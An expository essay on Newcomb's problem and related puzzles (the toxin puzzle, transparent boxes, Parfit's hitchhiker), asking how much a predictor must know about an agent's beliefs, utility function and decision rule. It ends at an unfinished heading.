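# Predictors That Know Everything an Agent Knows: Omniscience, Utility Functions and Newcomb-like Problems

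## Newcomb's problem and what a predictor might know

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. A predictor forecasts whether an agent will take one box or two and fills the boxes based on that forecast, and then the agent chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Philosophers have since built related puzzles around a being or machine that predicts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly. Online discussions often call this predictor Omega.

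The usual statement of Newcomb's problem describes what the predictor does but very little of what it knows, so it leaves open whether the predictor must be omniscient. Predicting an agent's choices seems to require intimate knowledge of the agent. One could argue that the predictor must therefore know everything the agent knows, including what the agent wants, and that this makes it effectively omniscient.

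The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a version of the problem in which a clear box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. The predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it predicts that the agent will take both. The predictor is reliable and makes its prediction before the agent chooses, and the agent knows all of this.

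| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick returned to the puzzle in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column in which Gardner gave him space to answer readers' letters. He suggested that the predictor might be a graduate student from another planet, who measures the state of human brains to test a theory of psychology, or it might be God. These two would know vastly different amounts, and Nozick let the reader choose between them. He added that the predictor knows that the agent knows the rules, and that it leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees the agent leaving the choice to chance.

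### Two ways to choose

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the payoff the agent can expect given the news that it has done them. Taking only the opaque box would be very good news, since it would suggest that the million is there. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works through the sums. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, and suppose that it is the same whichever choice the agent makes. The expected payoffs are then:

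- opaque box only: R × $1,000,000
- both boxes: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

Taking only the opaque box has the higher expected payoff when 1,000,000R is greater than 1,000 + 1,000,000 − 1,000,000R. Collecting the terms in R gives 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, the agent can expect $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both.

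A follower of EDT will take only the opaque box if the predictor is slightly better than a coin toss. Even if the opaque box might hold only ten times what the clear box holds, Neal puts the threshold at 0.55. But he adds that R, the predictor's success rate, must be right for this agent given everything it knows, including what it knows about itself. An agent with good reason to think that the predictor does badly with people like it can't use the success rate for people in general.

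Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the payoff the agent can expect them to cause. Nothing the agent does now can put money into the opaque box or take it out. Let p be the agent's degree of belief, before it chooses, that the million is already there. The sums become:

- opaque box only: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

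Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of p. The predictor's accuracy R doesn't appear in the sums, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes however good the predictor is. The table shows the same thing without probabilities, since the payoff in each column is $1,000 more in the lower row than in the upper one. Decision theorists say that taking both *dominates* taking one.

Readers have always split over this. By Nozick's count, which Gardner printed, 89 of the first 148 letters favoured the opaque box alone and 37 favoured both. Thirteen correspondents thought the conditions of the problem impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that supposing such a predictor to exist leads to a contradiction. (The remaining five recommended cheating.)

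Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a good argument for taking both boxes. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave the agent better off. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent can follow her advice without looking at the signal, and arguably without having the friend. People who take one box reply that they almost always leave with $1 million, while those who take both almost always leave with $1,000. Defenders of taking both answer that the predictor offered the first group better boxes, and that each person in that group would have left with $1,000 more by taking both.

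EDT and CDT conflict even when the predictor is fallible, and a fallible predictor need not be anywhere near omniscient. Nozick thought that opinions would divide only when the predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about people, and points out that later writers often stipulate a predictor who is right only 90 percent of the time. Some theorists hold that a completely reliable predictor makes taking only the opaque box the obvious choice, since the only outcomes left are a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this as too simple, on the ground that an agent who took one box would still have done better by taking both.

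### Utility functions, decision rules and mental states

The sums above treat dollars as a measure of how much the agent wants each outcome. Decision theorists instead use a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. These numbers are meant to show both the order of the agent's preferences and how large one gap in preference is compared with another.

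The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example about holidays to show where such numbers come from. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can find out where Bangkok falls between the other two by offering her a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varying the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and we assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4.

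But the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way from the lowest number to the highest. Each new number is four times the old one, plus one. The two scales describe the same wants, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that 20 degrees Celsius is double 10 degrees, but in Fahrenheit these temperatures are 68 and 50, so the doubling depends on the scale.

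Changing the scale of a utility function never changes what an agent should do. Multiplying every utility by a positive number *a* and adding a constant *b* changes the expected utility of every act in the same way, because the probabilities of an act's outcomes add up to 1. The act with the highest expected utility therefore stays the same. This means a predictor has no true zero or true unit to discover. It knows an agent's utility function if it knows how the agent ranks outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, and it can use any scale that preserves these comparisons.

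How much an agent values each sum can change what a follower of EDT should choose. The threshold of 0.5005 assumes that utility rises in proportion to money, and Nozick noted in Gardner that the cutoff would be different without this assumption. A debtor who needs $1,000 tonight and has little use for more might assign a utility of 0 to nothing, 9 to $1,000, and 10 to either of the two large sums. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, taking only the opaque box has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and taking both has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 9.1. Following EDT, the debtor takes both boxes, whereas someone who valued every dollar equally would take only the opaque one.

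To choose, an agent needs both a utility function and a *decision rule*, the procedure that takes it from beliefs and utilities to a choice. EDT and CDT are both decision rules, and two agents who agree about every fact of the setup and value money in the same way can still choose differently because they follow different rules. Knowing what an agent wants may therefore not be enough to know what it will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and its desires or values completely determine its choice on any occasion, though this view has critics. A predictor who relied on it would at least have to know which rule connects the agent's beliefs and desires to its choice.

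The broadest notion is the agent's *mental state*, which here means everything in its mind that bears on the choice. It includes what the agent knows, what it wrongly believes, what it wants, its decision rule, and its dispositions, such as a habit of changing its mind at the last minute. The agent may be unaware of some of this. Suppose it leaves the notes in the clear box because it wrongly believes they are forged. A false belief isn't knowledge, so a complete list of what the agent knows would omit this belief unless the agent also knew that it held it.

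### Five grades of predictor

With these terms, we can describe more exactly how much a predictor might know. The grades below run from the least demanding description to the most.

1. The predictor has a good record. In a story by Leslie (1991), a "Professor Laplace" has forecast the narrator's choice of boxes twenty thousand times and has never been wrong.
2. The predictor knows everything the agent knows, an assumption that can go by the name of *knowledge inclusion*. Imagine a being with a full copy of the agent's knowledge, down to the drawer where the spare key lies.
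3. The predictor knows the agent's whole mental state. The demon in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* scans the agent's brain the night before; suppose that her scan is so complete that it shows every false belief and unnoticed habit.
4. The predictor knows every truth about the agent, including what it will choose. This is *omniscience about the agent*. Such a being could write the agent's full biography in advance and still have no idea how many moons circle a planet in some distant galaxy.
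5. The predictor knows every truth whatever, as Nozick's God would.

A predictor can achieve a good record with surprisingly little information. Neal discusses a vignette by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle named Cassandra is right 99 percent of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and correctly predicts that the contestant will take both boxes. Neal thinks such forecasters could exist, because groups of people differ in almost every habit anyone has measured and so very probably differ in how often they take one box. A predictor with past data could sort people into categories and predict each category's usual choice, while knowing far less about any of these people than they know about themselves.

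Neal also thinks the vignette, as written, isn't a proper Newcomb problem because of what the contestant knows about the predictor. She knows what Cassandra asked her and how philosophy students tend to choose, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. If she were new to philosophy and had no idea how her fellow students choose, she might treat her own choice as a clue to theirs, and so to Cassandra's forecast. Neal's own predictor is part of the physical world and can't look into the future, which rules out omniscience from the start. He argues, though, that nearly perfect accuracy would require simulating the agent's thoughts.

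In most cases, a predictor that meets one grade also meets the next one down. A being who knows every truth knows every truth about the agent, including those about its mental state. If the predictor knows that the agent knows something, it can infer that the thing is true, because nobody can know a falsehood. The exception is the last step, because knowledge inclusion doesn't guarantee a good record. A predictor could share all of the agent's knowledge and still misjudge it because it doesn't know about a want or false belief of which the agent itself is unaware.

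Moving from one grade of predictor to a higher one always takes a further argument. Professor Laplace's twenty thousand successes are excellent evidence that he will be right again, but very weak evidence that he knows other things the agent knows, such as where the spare key is. Even a predictor with a perfect scan of the agent's mind can know the choice only if the scanned mental state settles what the agent will do. The tempting argument from foresight to omniscience moves up several of these grades in a couple of sentences. The dispute over omniscient predictors is about when one may infer a higher grade from a lower one, and what assumptions that requires.

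## The argument that the predictor must know the agent's utility function

Anyone who can predict what a person will do with two boxes of money would seem to know what that person wants. The predictor knows everything the agent knows, and the agent knows its own utility function, so the predictor knows it too. This argument seems to have no standard statement, so the version below is a reconstruction.

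Some versions of Newcomb's problem make the argument unnecessary. The forum post *Newcomb's Problem* describes Omega as "all knowing", so Omega knows the agent's utility function by stipulation, provided that the agent has one. Another post, *my fundamental question about omega*, defines Omega only as a perfect predictor that bears no malice toward anyone. That definition doesn't include knowledge of the agent's utilities, so showing that this Omega knows them requires an argument.

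### The argument in symbols

Let Kₐ(s) mean that the agent knows the statement s, and let Kₚ(s) mean that the predictor knows it. Let U be the true statement of the agent's utility function. For the traveller choosing among three cities, U would include the fact that Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

1. For every statement s, if Kₐ(s), then Kₚ(s).
2. Kₐ(U).
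3. Therefore, Kₚ(U).

The first line is knowledge inclusion, which applies to every statement, including U. Together with the second line, it implies the third. The argument is valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if both premises are true.

The argument can also be made using a definition of knowledge common in computer science. *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1995) counts an agent as knowing a fact when the fact holds in every possible world that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one. Knowledge inclusion then means that the predictor has ruled out every world that the agent has ruled out, and perhaps more. If the agent has ruled out all the worlds in which its utility function differs from U, so has the predictor.

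The second premise requires the agent to know a true statement about its own wants, not just to have wants and act on them. A cat that prefers fish to chicken may act on that preference without knowing about it.

The first premise needs its own support, since Cassandra could forecast a philosophy student's choice while knowing almost nothing about her. Neal came closest to providing it in an earlier paper, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He grants that some actions are easy to predict, but holds that only a being who knew almost every detail of our memories and inclinations could predict other actions with high accuracy. "Almost every detail" is less than everything the agent knows, but our inclinations also include some we don't know we have, so Neal's point better supports an argument that starts from the agent's whole mind.

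*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) expresses something close to the first premise in terms of probability. The paper divides the agent into Emma, who has the beliefs, and Dan, who makes the decision. In one case, Emma expects Omega to share her prior (the probabilities she started with) and to have more data than she does, so Omega would have learned everything she has. But Emma may know Dan imperfectly, and Omega can't learn from her data what she hasn't learned about him.

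### Agents who do not know what they want

Philosophers call a person omniscient about her own mental states if being in a state is enough for her to know that she is in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), contemporary philosophers generally deny that we are like this. The entry gives the example of Kate, who trusts her therapist and believes him when he wrongly tells her that she resents her mother. Kate then has a false belief about her attitude and is unaware of her real one. Some philosophers defend weaker claims, but these are often limited to pains and other sensations, and a utility function covers much more than that.

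Precision is a further difficulty. The philosopher Timothy Williamson imagines someone who feels cold at dawn and warms up slowly until noon. At some point she only just feels cold, and correctly believes that she does. A moment later she is slightly warmer and may no longer feel cold, in which case the same belief would be false. Williamson infers that her earlier belief wasn't safe enough from error to count as knowledge. Keith DeRose replies that this threatens only marginal cases, since someone who is freezing can surely know that she feels cold.

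That reply is less helpful for utilities, because we measure them by the point at which an agent's preference switches. The traveller would have to know that she switches from the certain trip to the lottery at 0.75 and not at 0.74. Still, a rough version of the second premise is often enough for Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, a follower of EDT who values money roughly in proportion to its amount will take one box even if she misjudges her own utilities considerably.

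Psychologists have found larger errors, though some bear only indirectly on wants. In a study Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, subjects said they preferred a product for its quality, when its position among its competitors seemed to have driven their preference. The subjects were wrong about why they preferred it, but they presumably knew that they did. Wilson later conceded that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes lie in the conscious self.

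The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes much further, arguing in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of …* that we work out our own attitudes the way we work out other people's, by interpreting evidence. On his view, we have some extra evidence in our own case, such as inner speech and mental images, but we never observe our beliefs, desires or decisions directly.

His main example comes from experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Students who strongly oppose higher tuition fees, for instance, write in favour of them. Those who feel they had little choice about writing the essay still report their old opinion. Those who feel they chose freely report much weaker opposition, and sometimes support, although their essays are typically no better argued. In related experiments, the order of the questions matters. If the experimenter first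 asks how important the issue is, subjects who rated it highly a few weeks earlier call it unimportant, and then report the same opposition as before.

Carruthers thinks that people feel bad when they freely choose to write the essay, and that they then choose whichever answer relieves the feeling. If they could see directly that they still opposed the fees, they would know they were lying, and would presumably feel worse.

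One philosopher commenting on Carruthers's essay objected that believers in privileged access have always allowed for mistakes, so refuting them would take data showing that we are as bad at reading our own minds as other people's. The commentator also wondered how anyone could learn that her inner speech matches her beliefs without some other access to those beliefs. These are reasonable objections to Carruthers's theory, but they don't show that the second premise is true, because it fails if the agent has even one relevant want that it doesn't know about. Carruthers accepts that people's reports of their attitudes are generally reliable, and the premise is probably close to true for most people most of the time, though hardly anyone meets it exactly.

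A small error can reverse a prediction. Call an agent *self-opaque* if it has wants it doesn't know about. Vera follows CDT and sincerely says that she cares only about money. Without realising it, she also hates to look greedy, about as much as she would hate to lose $2,000, and reaching for the clear box as well would look greedy. If p is her degree of belief that the million is there, her expected utilities in dollars are:

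- opaque box only: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 − $2,000

Vera's hidden desire makes taking only the opaque box worth $1,000 more to her than taking both, so that is what she does. A predictor who knew only what Vera knows would have expected her to take both.

Knowledge inclusion leaves out the agent's false beliefs, which can also mislead a predictor. In an example from Brafman and Tennenholtz, a robot is looking for a can at one of three positions, A, B or C, and can recognise the can only from two metres away. The robot may believe, without knowing, that the can is at A or B. If the can is really at C, the robot will still set off toward A and B.

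### From the whole mind to the utility function

A better argument is that the predictor knows the agent's whole mental state, including its unnoticed wants and false beliefs, and that this mental state determines the agent's utility function, so the predictor knows the utility function too. Vera is not a counterexample, because her dislike of looking greedy is part of her mental state. One commenter on *my fundamental question about omega* similarly traces both Omega's prediction and the agent's decision to the same factors in the agent's decision process.

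But the argument is incomplete. Let M be a full description of the agent's mental state. The premises are Kₚ(M) and "if M, then U", and Kₚ(U) doesn't follow from them. An example from Neal illustrates this. A person could decide to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She has known the digits for years, and they determine what she will do, but she is unlikely to know whether the sum is even until she adds them up.

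The argument works only if the agent has a utility function. Numbers can represent an agent's preferences only if those preferences meet certain conditions. Suppose our traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Cardiff's utility would then have to be higher than Bangkok's, Bangkok's higher than Amsterdam's, and Amsterdam's higher than Cardiff's, which is impossible. A predictor could therefore scan her mind perfectly and forecast each of her bookings correctly without knowing her utility function, because she doesn't have one.

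The predictor must also know how minds and utilities are linked, or in symbols, Kₚ(if M, then U). Even someone with a perfect wiring diagram of a brain would need a theory of which features amount to preferring Cardiff to Bangkok, and of what makes that preference strong or weak. The agent can't always help, since it may understand itself as poorly as Vera does.

Finally, the predictor has to draw the conclusion from what it knows. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they reason about, remarks that a Bayesian agent who knows its own source code should know its own action. It contrasts this ideal reasoner with realistic agents, who aren't logically omniscient. Similarly, a predictor with a complete brain scan may have far more data than it can work through before the agent enters the room. The possible-worlds definition of knowledge hides this difficulty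 because it implies that everyone knows all the consequences of what they know, so the woman with the phone number would already have known the answer.

With these additions the argument is valid and no longer depends on the agent's self-knowledge. But it now requires a much more capable predictor, with a correct theory of how wants arise from minds and enough reasoning power to apply it.

### Same wants, opposite choices

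The agent's decision rule can still defeat a predictor who knows its utility function. Edith and Carl both want only money, and value every dollar equally. Both believe that the predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever choice a person makes. Before thinking it over, each also believes that he or she is as likely to take one box as two. They therefore agree on the probability that the million is in the opaque box:

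0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Edith follows EDT, and Carl follows CDT.

| Expected payoff | Edith (EDT) | Carl (CDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $900,000 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $501,000 |

Edith takes one box, based on the figures worked out earlier for a predictor of this accuracy. Carl takes both boxes. He uses 0.5 in both of his sums, and would still favour both boxes by $1,000 if he changed that number.

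Suppose the predictor has a file on each of them that lists their utilities and their beliefs about the setup, and the two files are identical. If the predictor has no other information, it must make the same prediction for both, and will be wrong about one of them. Neal therefore expects much of a predictor's skill to lie in foreseeing which decision method a person will use, whether or not it is rational. He points out that if everyone were perfectly rational, they would all choose alike and the predictor's task would be trivial.

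Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, describes a defence of EDT that reverses knowledge inclusion. It holds that an agent who knows her beliefs and desires knows everything the predictor could know, because nothing else affects her decision. But Edith and Carl decide differently despite having the same desires and the same beliefs about the setup, because they use different decision rules.

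Knowing the agent's utilities may still help the predictor forecast the choice. The predictor also needs to know them in puzzles whose payoffs are set in the agent's own utilities, because it couldn't set those payoffs from the choice alone.

### What a foreseen choice reveals

The inference fails in the other direction as well. Carl takes both boxes because he follows CDT. The debtor who needs $1,000 tonight follows EDT, but he also takes both boxes because he has little use for more than $1,000. A predictor who foresees only that a person will take both boxes can't tell which of these reasons explains the choice.

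The forum essay *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* discusses a similar ambiguity. Omega rescues a stranded traveller only if it foresees that he will pay afterwards, and he does pay. His utility function may explain the payment, if he cares about Omega's welfare as well as his own. Or he may care nothing for Omega and pay because his decision theory tells him to, without which Omega would never have rescued him.

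Foreseeing more choices would not remove the ambiguity, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an observer who can predict perfectly what a human will do in every situation that could arise. This complete pattern of behaviour is the human's *policy*. The observer tries to split the policy into a *reward function*, which represents what the human wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the human's biases. They prove that any reward function fits the policy, given a suitable planner, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the same policy.

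Their construction gives at least three odd explanations of why Carl takes both boxes:

- He wants nothing at all, and his planner simply produces this behaviour.
- He wants to take both boxes for its own sake, and picks whatever he wants most at each moment.
- He hates taking both boxes, and always picks whatever he wants least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, because absurd explanations like these are among the simplest available. They also argue that we can take a sensible explanation, reverse both the wants and the planner, and get one that is about equally simple. Unlike the basic theorem, these claims depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, so they are only partly formal. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about human rationality or human wants that it can't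 derive from observing behaviour.

A predictor that has scanned Carl's brain has evidence that this observer lacks, and could probably rule out that Carl hates what he does. But to do so, it would have to know how Carl's brain states are linked to his wants, which the argument from the whole mind also had to assume.

### Predicting from ascribed beliefs and goals

A predictor can also make good use of a utility function without having discovered it. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe how an observer might predict a machine by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, even if nothing in the machine resembles either. Their model consists of beliefs, a utility function and a *decision criterion*, a rule for choosing when the outcome is uncertain. They assume the agent always follows the plan that looks best by this criterion, given its beliefs and utilities. To predict the agent, the observer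 works out which beliefs would make its past behaviour the best available, updates those beliefs for anything the agent has since observed, and predicts the action that now looks best.

The robot looking for the can has a utility of 30 minus the number of metres it travels, and it chooses the plan whose worst outcome is best. Going to A first would take about 11 metres and continuing to B another 4, so this plan yields 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B. The observer watches the robot set off along a path toward the left. A robot that considered only one position possible would head straight for it, and one that considered all three possible would keep nearer the middle, so the path fits only the belief that the can is at A or B. The observer therefore predicts that the robot will carry on until it is close enough to see, and then turn right toward B if it sees the can there.

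Brafman and Tennenholtz also need the agent's beliefs to change in an orderly way, because otherwise its past behaviour would be little guide to its future behaviour. They assume that new information only narrows down the possibilities the agent takes seriously, unless it rules out all of them. This assumption is weak, because they prove that an observer who can ascribe beliefs to the agent at the start, and again after each such surprise, can ascribe beliefs that change in this orderly way throughout.

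The observer in this example infers the robot's beliefs, but is told its utilities and decision criterion at the start. If the robot were instead built to stay close to the left-hand wall, the observer could not tell from the same path where it expected to find the can. Since the beliefs and goals are only ascribed to the robot, the forecast can be right even if the robot has no utility function in any deeper sense.

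Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how much this kind of prediction can establish about an AI system in a new environment. Their observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utilities, and may assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs. They also assume that the agent is right about the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer does not know the rest of the agent's internal model of causes and effects.

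In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, two of which have good blood pressure. The AI must now treat patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen. In one, treatment 0 would succeed for 20 percent of these new patients and treatment 1 for 80 percent, so the AI would choose treatment 1. In the other, treatment 0 would succeed for 80 percent and treatment 1 for 40 percent, so the AI would choose treatment 0.

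The models can differ because nobody has seen how the other three kinds of patient respond when their blood pressure is good. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can overcome this ignorance. In a simple case like this one, the observer can rule out a treatment if and only if the worst case for the other treatment is better than the best case for this one. The worst case is that a treatment fails for all the patients whose response is unknown, and the best case is that it succeeds for all of them:

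- treatment 0: between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8
- treatment 1: between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1

These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The observer does better if the new condition was already common in the old environment, because fewer responses are then unknown. Bellot and colleagues also prove that watching the agent in several environments tightens the limits. But if the agent learns only that some part of its environment will change, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. They add in their conference poster that the limits are looser if the agent is only approximately competent, and tighter if the observer already knows something about the agent's causal assumptions.

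For most people, a room with two boxes and a predictor would be a new environment. A predictor who had only watched them shop and gamble might know exactly how much they valued money without knowing whether they thought their choice could affect what was in the box. The theorems don't apply to a predictor who can read an agent's internal model directly. Such a predictor could learn the agent's beliefs about cause and effect, which can't be inferred from its utility function.

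## What each puzzle requires the predictor to know

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor needs to know only whether the agent will take one box or two. The agent actually makes this choice, so observers can check the prediction. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* recovers the classical version of the puzzle by assuming that Omega knows the agent's decision process and every input to it. That knowledge may be sufficient, but it isn't necessary, since Cassandra can predict the choice by asking whether the contestant studies philosophy.

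The predictor may need to know a great deal about the agent to forecast even a single yes-or-no choice. Neal gives the agent ample time to think, with pencil and paper, after the predictor has filled the boxes, so the predictor must foresee what the agent will finally decide. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that this problem is "you-complete". In computer science, a problem is complete for a class if solving it would be enough to solve every other problem in the class. Similarly, the paper suggests, reliably predicting your choice of boxes would require a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of you, and that copy could presumably be used to predict everything else you do.

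Whether a predictor needs something like a copy of the agent depends on how reliable it has to be. It may well need one to be almost never wrong, even about people who change their minds halfway through. But EDT and CDT already conflict when the predictor is right 51 percent of the time, and that accuracy doesn't require a copy.

### An intention at midnight

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published his toxin puzzle in 1983. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, and you are free to change your mind.

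Suppose the million is worth 100 to you and the illness costs you 10.

| | You intend to drink at midnight | You don't intend to drink |
|---|---|---|
| You drink | 90 | −10 |
| You don't drink | 100 | 0 |

By the afternoon, not drinking is better by 10 whether or not you have been paid. Kavka argued that a rational person would know this at midnight, would therefore know that she wasn't going to drink, and so couldn't intend to. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that someone who had sincerely formed the intention should choose only among actions compatible with it, which would make drinking the toxin rational.

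The billionaire only needs to know whether you sincerely intend at midnight to drink the toxin, and doesn't have to settle this dispute or know what you will do in the afternoon. You earn the money if you have that intention but lose your nerve the next morning, and you get nothing if you drink on a whim without having intended to. Paying you according to a perfect forecast of your behaviour would therefore give the wrong result in both cases.

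The billionaire must be able to read your mind at one moment, which is in one respect harder than predicting a choice of boxes. Cassandra can count how many philosophy students took both boxes, but not how many people intended to drink a toxin, because an intention that someone later drops may leave no public trace. The billionaire would need something like a brain scan and a theory of which brain states are intentions.

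If the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn is right, the two puzzles are more alike than they look. As Neal reports his view, an agent facing Newcomb's boxes has in effect already decided before the prediction, even if it has never considered the question, because thinking about it only reveals a view the agent already held. Newcomb's predictor, like the other puzzle's, would then need to know only a fact about the present. Neal rejects this view because people can reconsider an opinion and reach a quite different one. He seems right about people in general, though some may be as settled as Spohn supposes.

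### When the agent can see both boxes

In another variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. One holds $1,000 as before, and the agent can see whether the other holds $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent therefore knows the predictor's forecast before choosing and can respond to it.

In some versions, the predictor follows the original rule and fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. The agent then has one of four policies, depending on what it would do if it saw that the box was full and what it would do if it saw that the box was empty.

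| Policy | If the predictor fills the box | If the predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
| Always take both | Prediction wrong | Prediction right |
| Conformist: one if full, both if empty | Prediction right | Prediction right |
| Contrarian: both if full, one if empty | Prediction wrong | Prediction wrong |

No predictor can be right about the contrarian. If it fills the box, the contrarian takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. If it leaves the box empty, the contrarian takes the empty box alone and gets nothing. The predictor may know the contrarian's policy perfectly, and this doesn't help, because whatever it does with the box leads the contrarian to do the opposite. (A light sensor and a switch would be enough to build a contrarian.)

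MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that making the predictor fallible doesn't solve this. Even a claim of 99 percent accuracy is false for contrarians, because the predictor is wrong about them every time.

The conformist causes the reverse problem. Whatever the predictor predicts about the conformist will be right, so knowing the agent doesn't settle which prediction to make. If the predictor fills the box, the conformist gets $1,000,000, and if it leaves the box empty, the conformist gets $1,000. Even a predictor who knew every fact about the conformist's mind would still have to pick one, and the payoff would depend on which it happened to pick.

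According to MacDermott and colleagues, the philosopher C. J. G. Meacham deals with contrarians by stipulating that agents may not follow contrarian policies. But this would still allow conformists, and it seems odd to keep a predictor accurate by restricting the agents it predicts.

MacDermott and colleagues prefer to change what the predictor forecasts. So do Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, who credit the variant to Gary Drescher. On their rule, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box *upon seeing that it is full*. The conformist would take only that box, so the predictor fills it, and this is now the only prediction that would be right. The contrarian would take both, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. The contrarian then takes only the empty box and gets nothing, but the prediction is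 still right because it was about what the contrarian would do if the box were full.

The payoff now depends heavily on how the agent responds to a full box. Followers of both EDT and CDT take both boxes when they can see the million, since their choice is no longer news about what is there. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, such an agent can expect:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

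MacDermott and colleagues compare this with an agent who has bound itself to take only the full box, and who remains free to take the $1,000 if it finds the other box empty:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

This revised rule avoids the contradiction, but it makes some forecasts impossible to check. The contrarian never sees a full box unless the predictor makes a mistake, yet the predictor must still correctly forecast what the contrarian would do if it saw one. That response is a *hypothetical choice*, meaning a choice in a situation the agent may never face.

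### A ride out of the desert

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take the agent to the city only if it will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive and give it to her. She cannot enforce this, but she can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

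Agents who follow CDT or EDT see nothing to gain from paying once they are safely in the city. If they know this about themselves, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will very probably leave them behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is equivalent to the problem with transparent boxes, which is easy to check with the payoffs. Count a free ride as 0, a ride followed by payment as −$1,000, and death as −$1,000,000. Adding the same constant to every payoff changes nothing that matters to the choice, so add $1,001,000:

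- rescued, doesn't pay: $1,001,000, the payoff for taking both boxes when the second is full
- rescued, pays: $1,000,000, the payoff for taking only the full box
- left in the desert: $1,000, the payoff for taking both boxes when the second is empty

The hitchhiker has only one choice to make, because an agent left in the desert never reaches the cash machine. The driver therefore needs to know only how the agent would act in the city.

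From a lie detector, the driver can directly learn only whether the agent believes its own promise, but she needs to know whether it will pay. The belief is a fact about the present, like the intention in Kavka's puzzle. Yudkowsky and Soares connect the two by assuming that the agent is smart enough to know what it would do on arrival. Without that assumption, an agent might sincerely promise to pay, then change its mind in the city and keep the money, even though the lie detector had worked perfectly. When they compare the hitchhiker with the transparent boxes, they describe the driver as predicting the payment itself, which she couldn't do with a lie detector alone if the agent didn't know what it would do.

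The driver's record of predictions is also hard to check, because she will find out at the cash machine if someone she rescued doesn't pay, but nobody will ever know whether someone she abandoned would have paid.

### The agent who never pays

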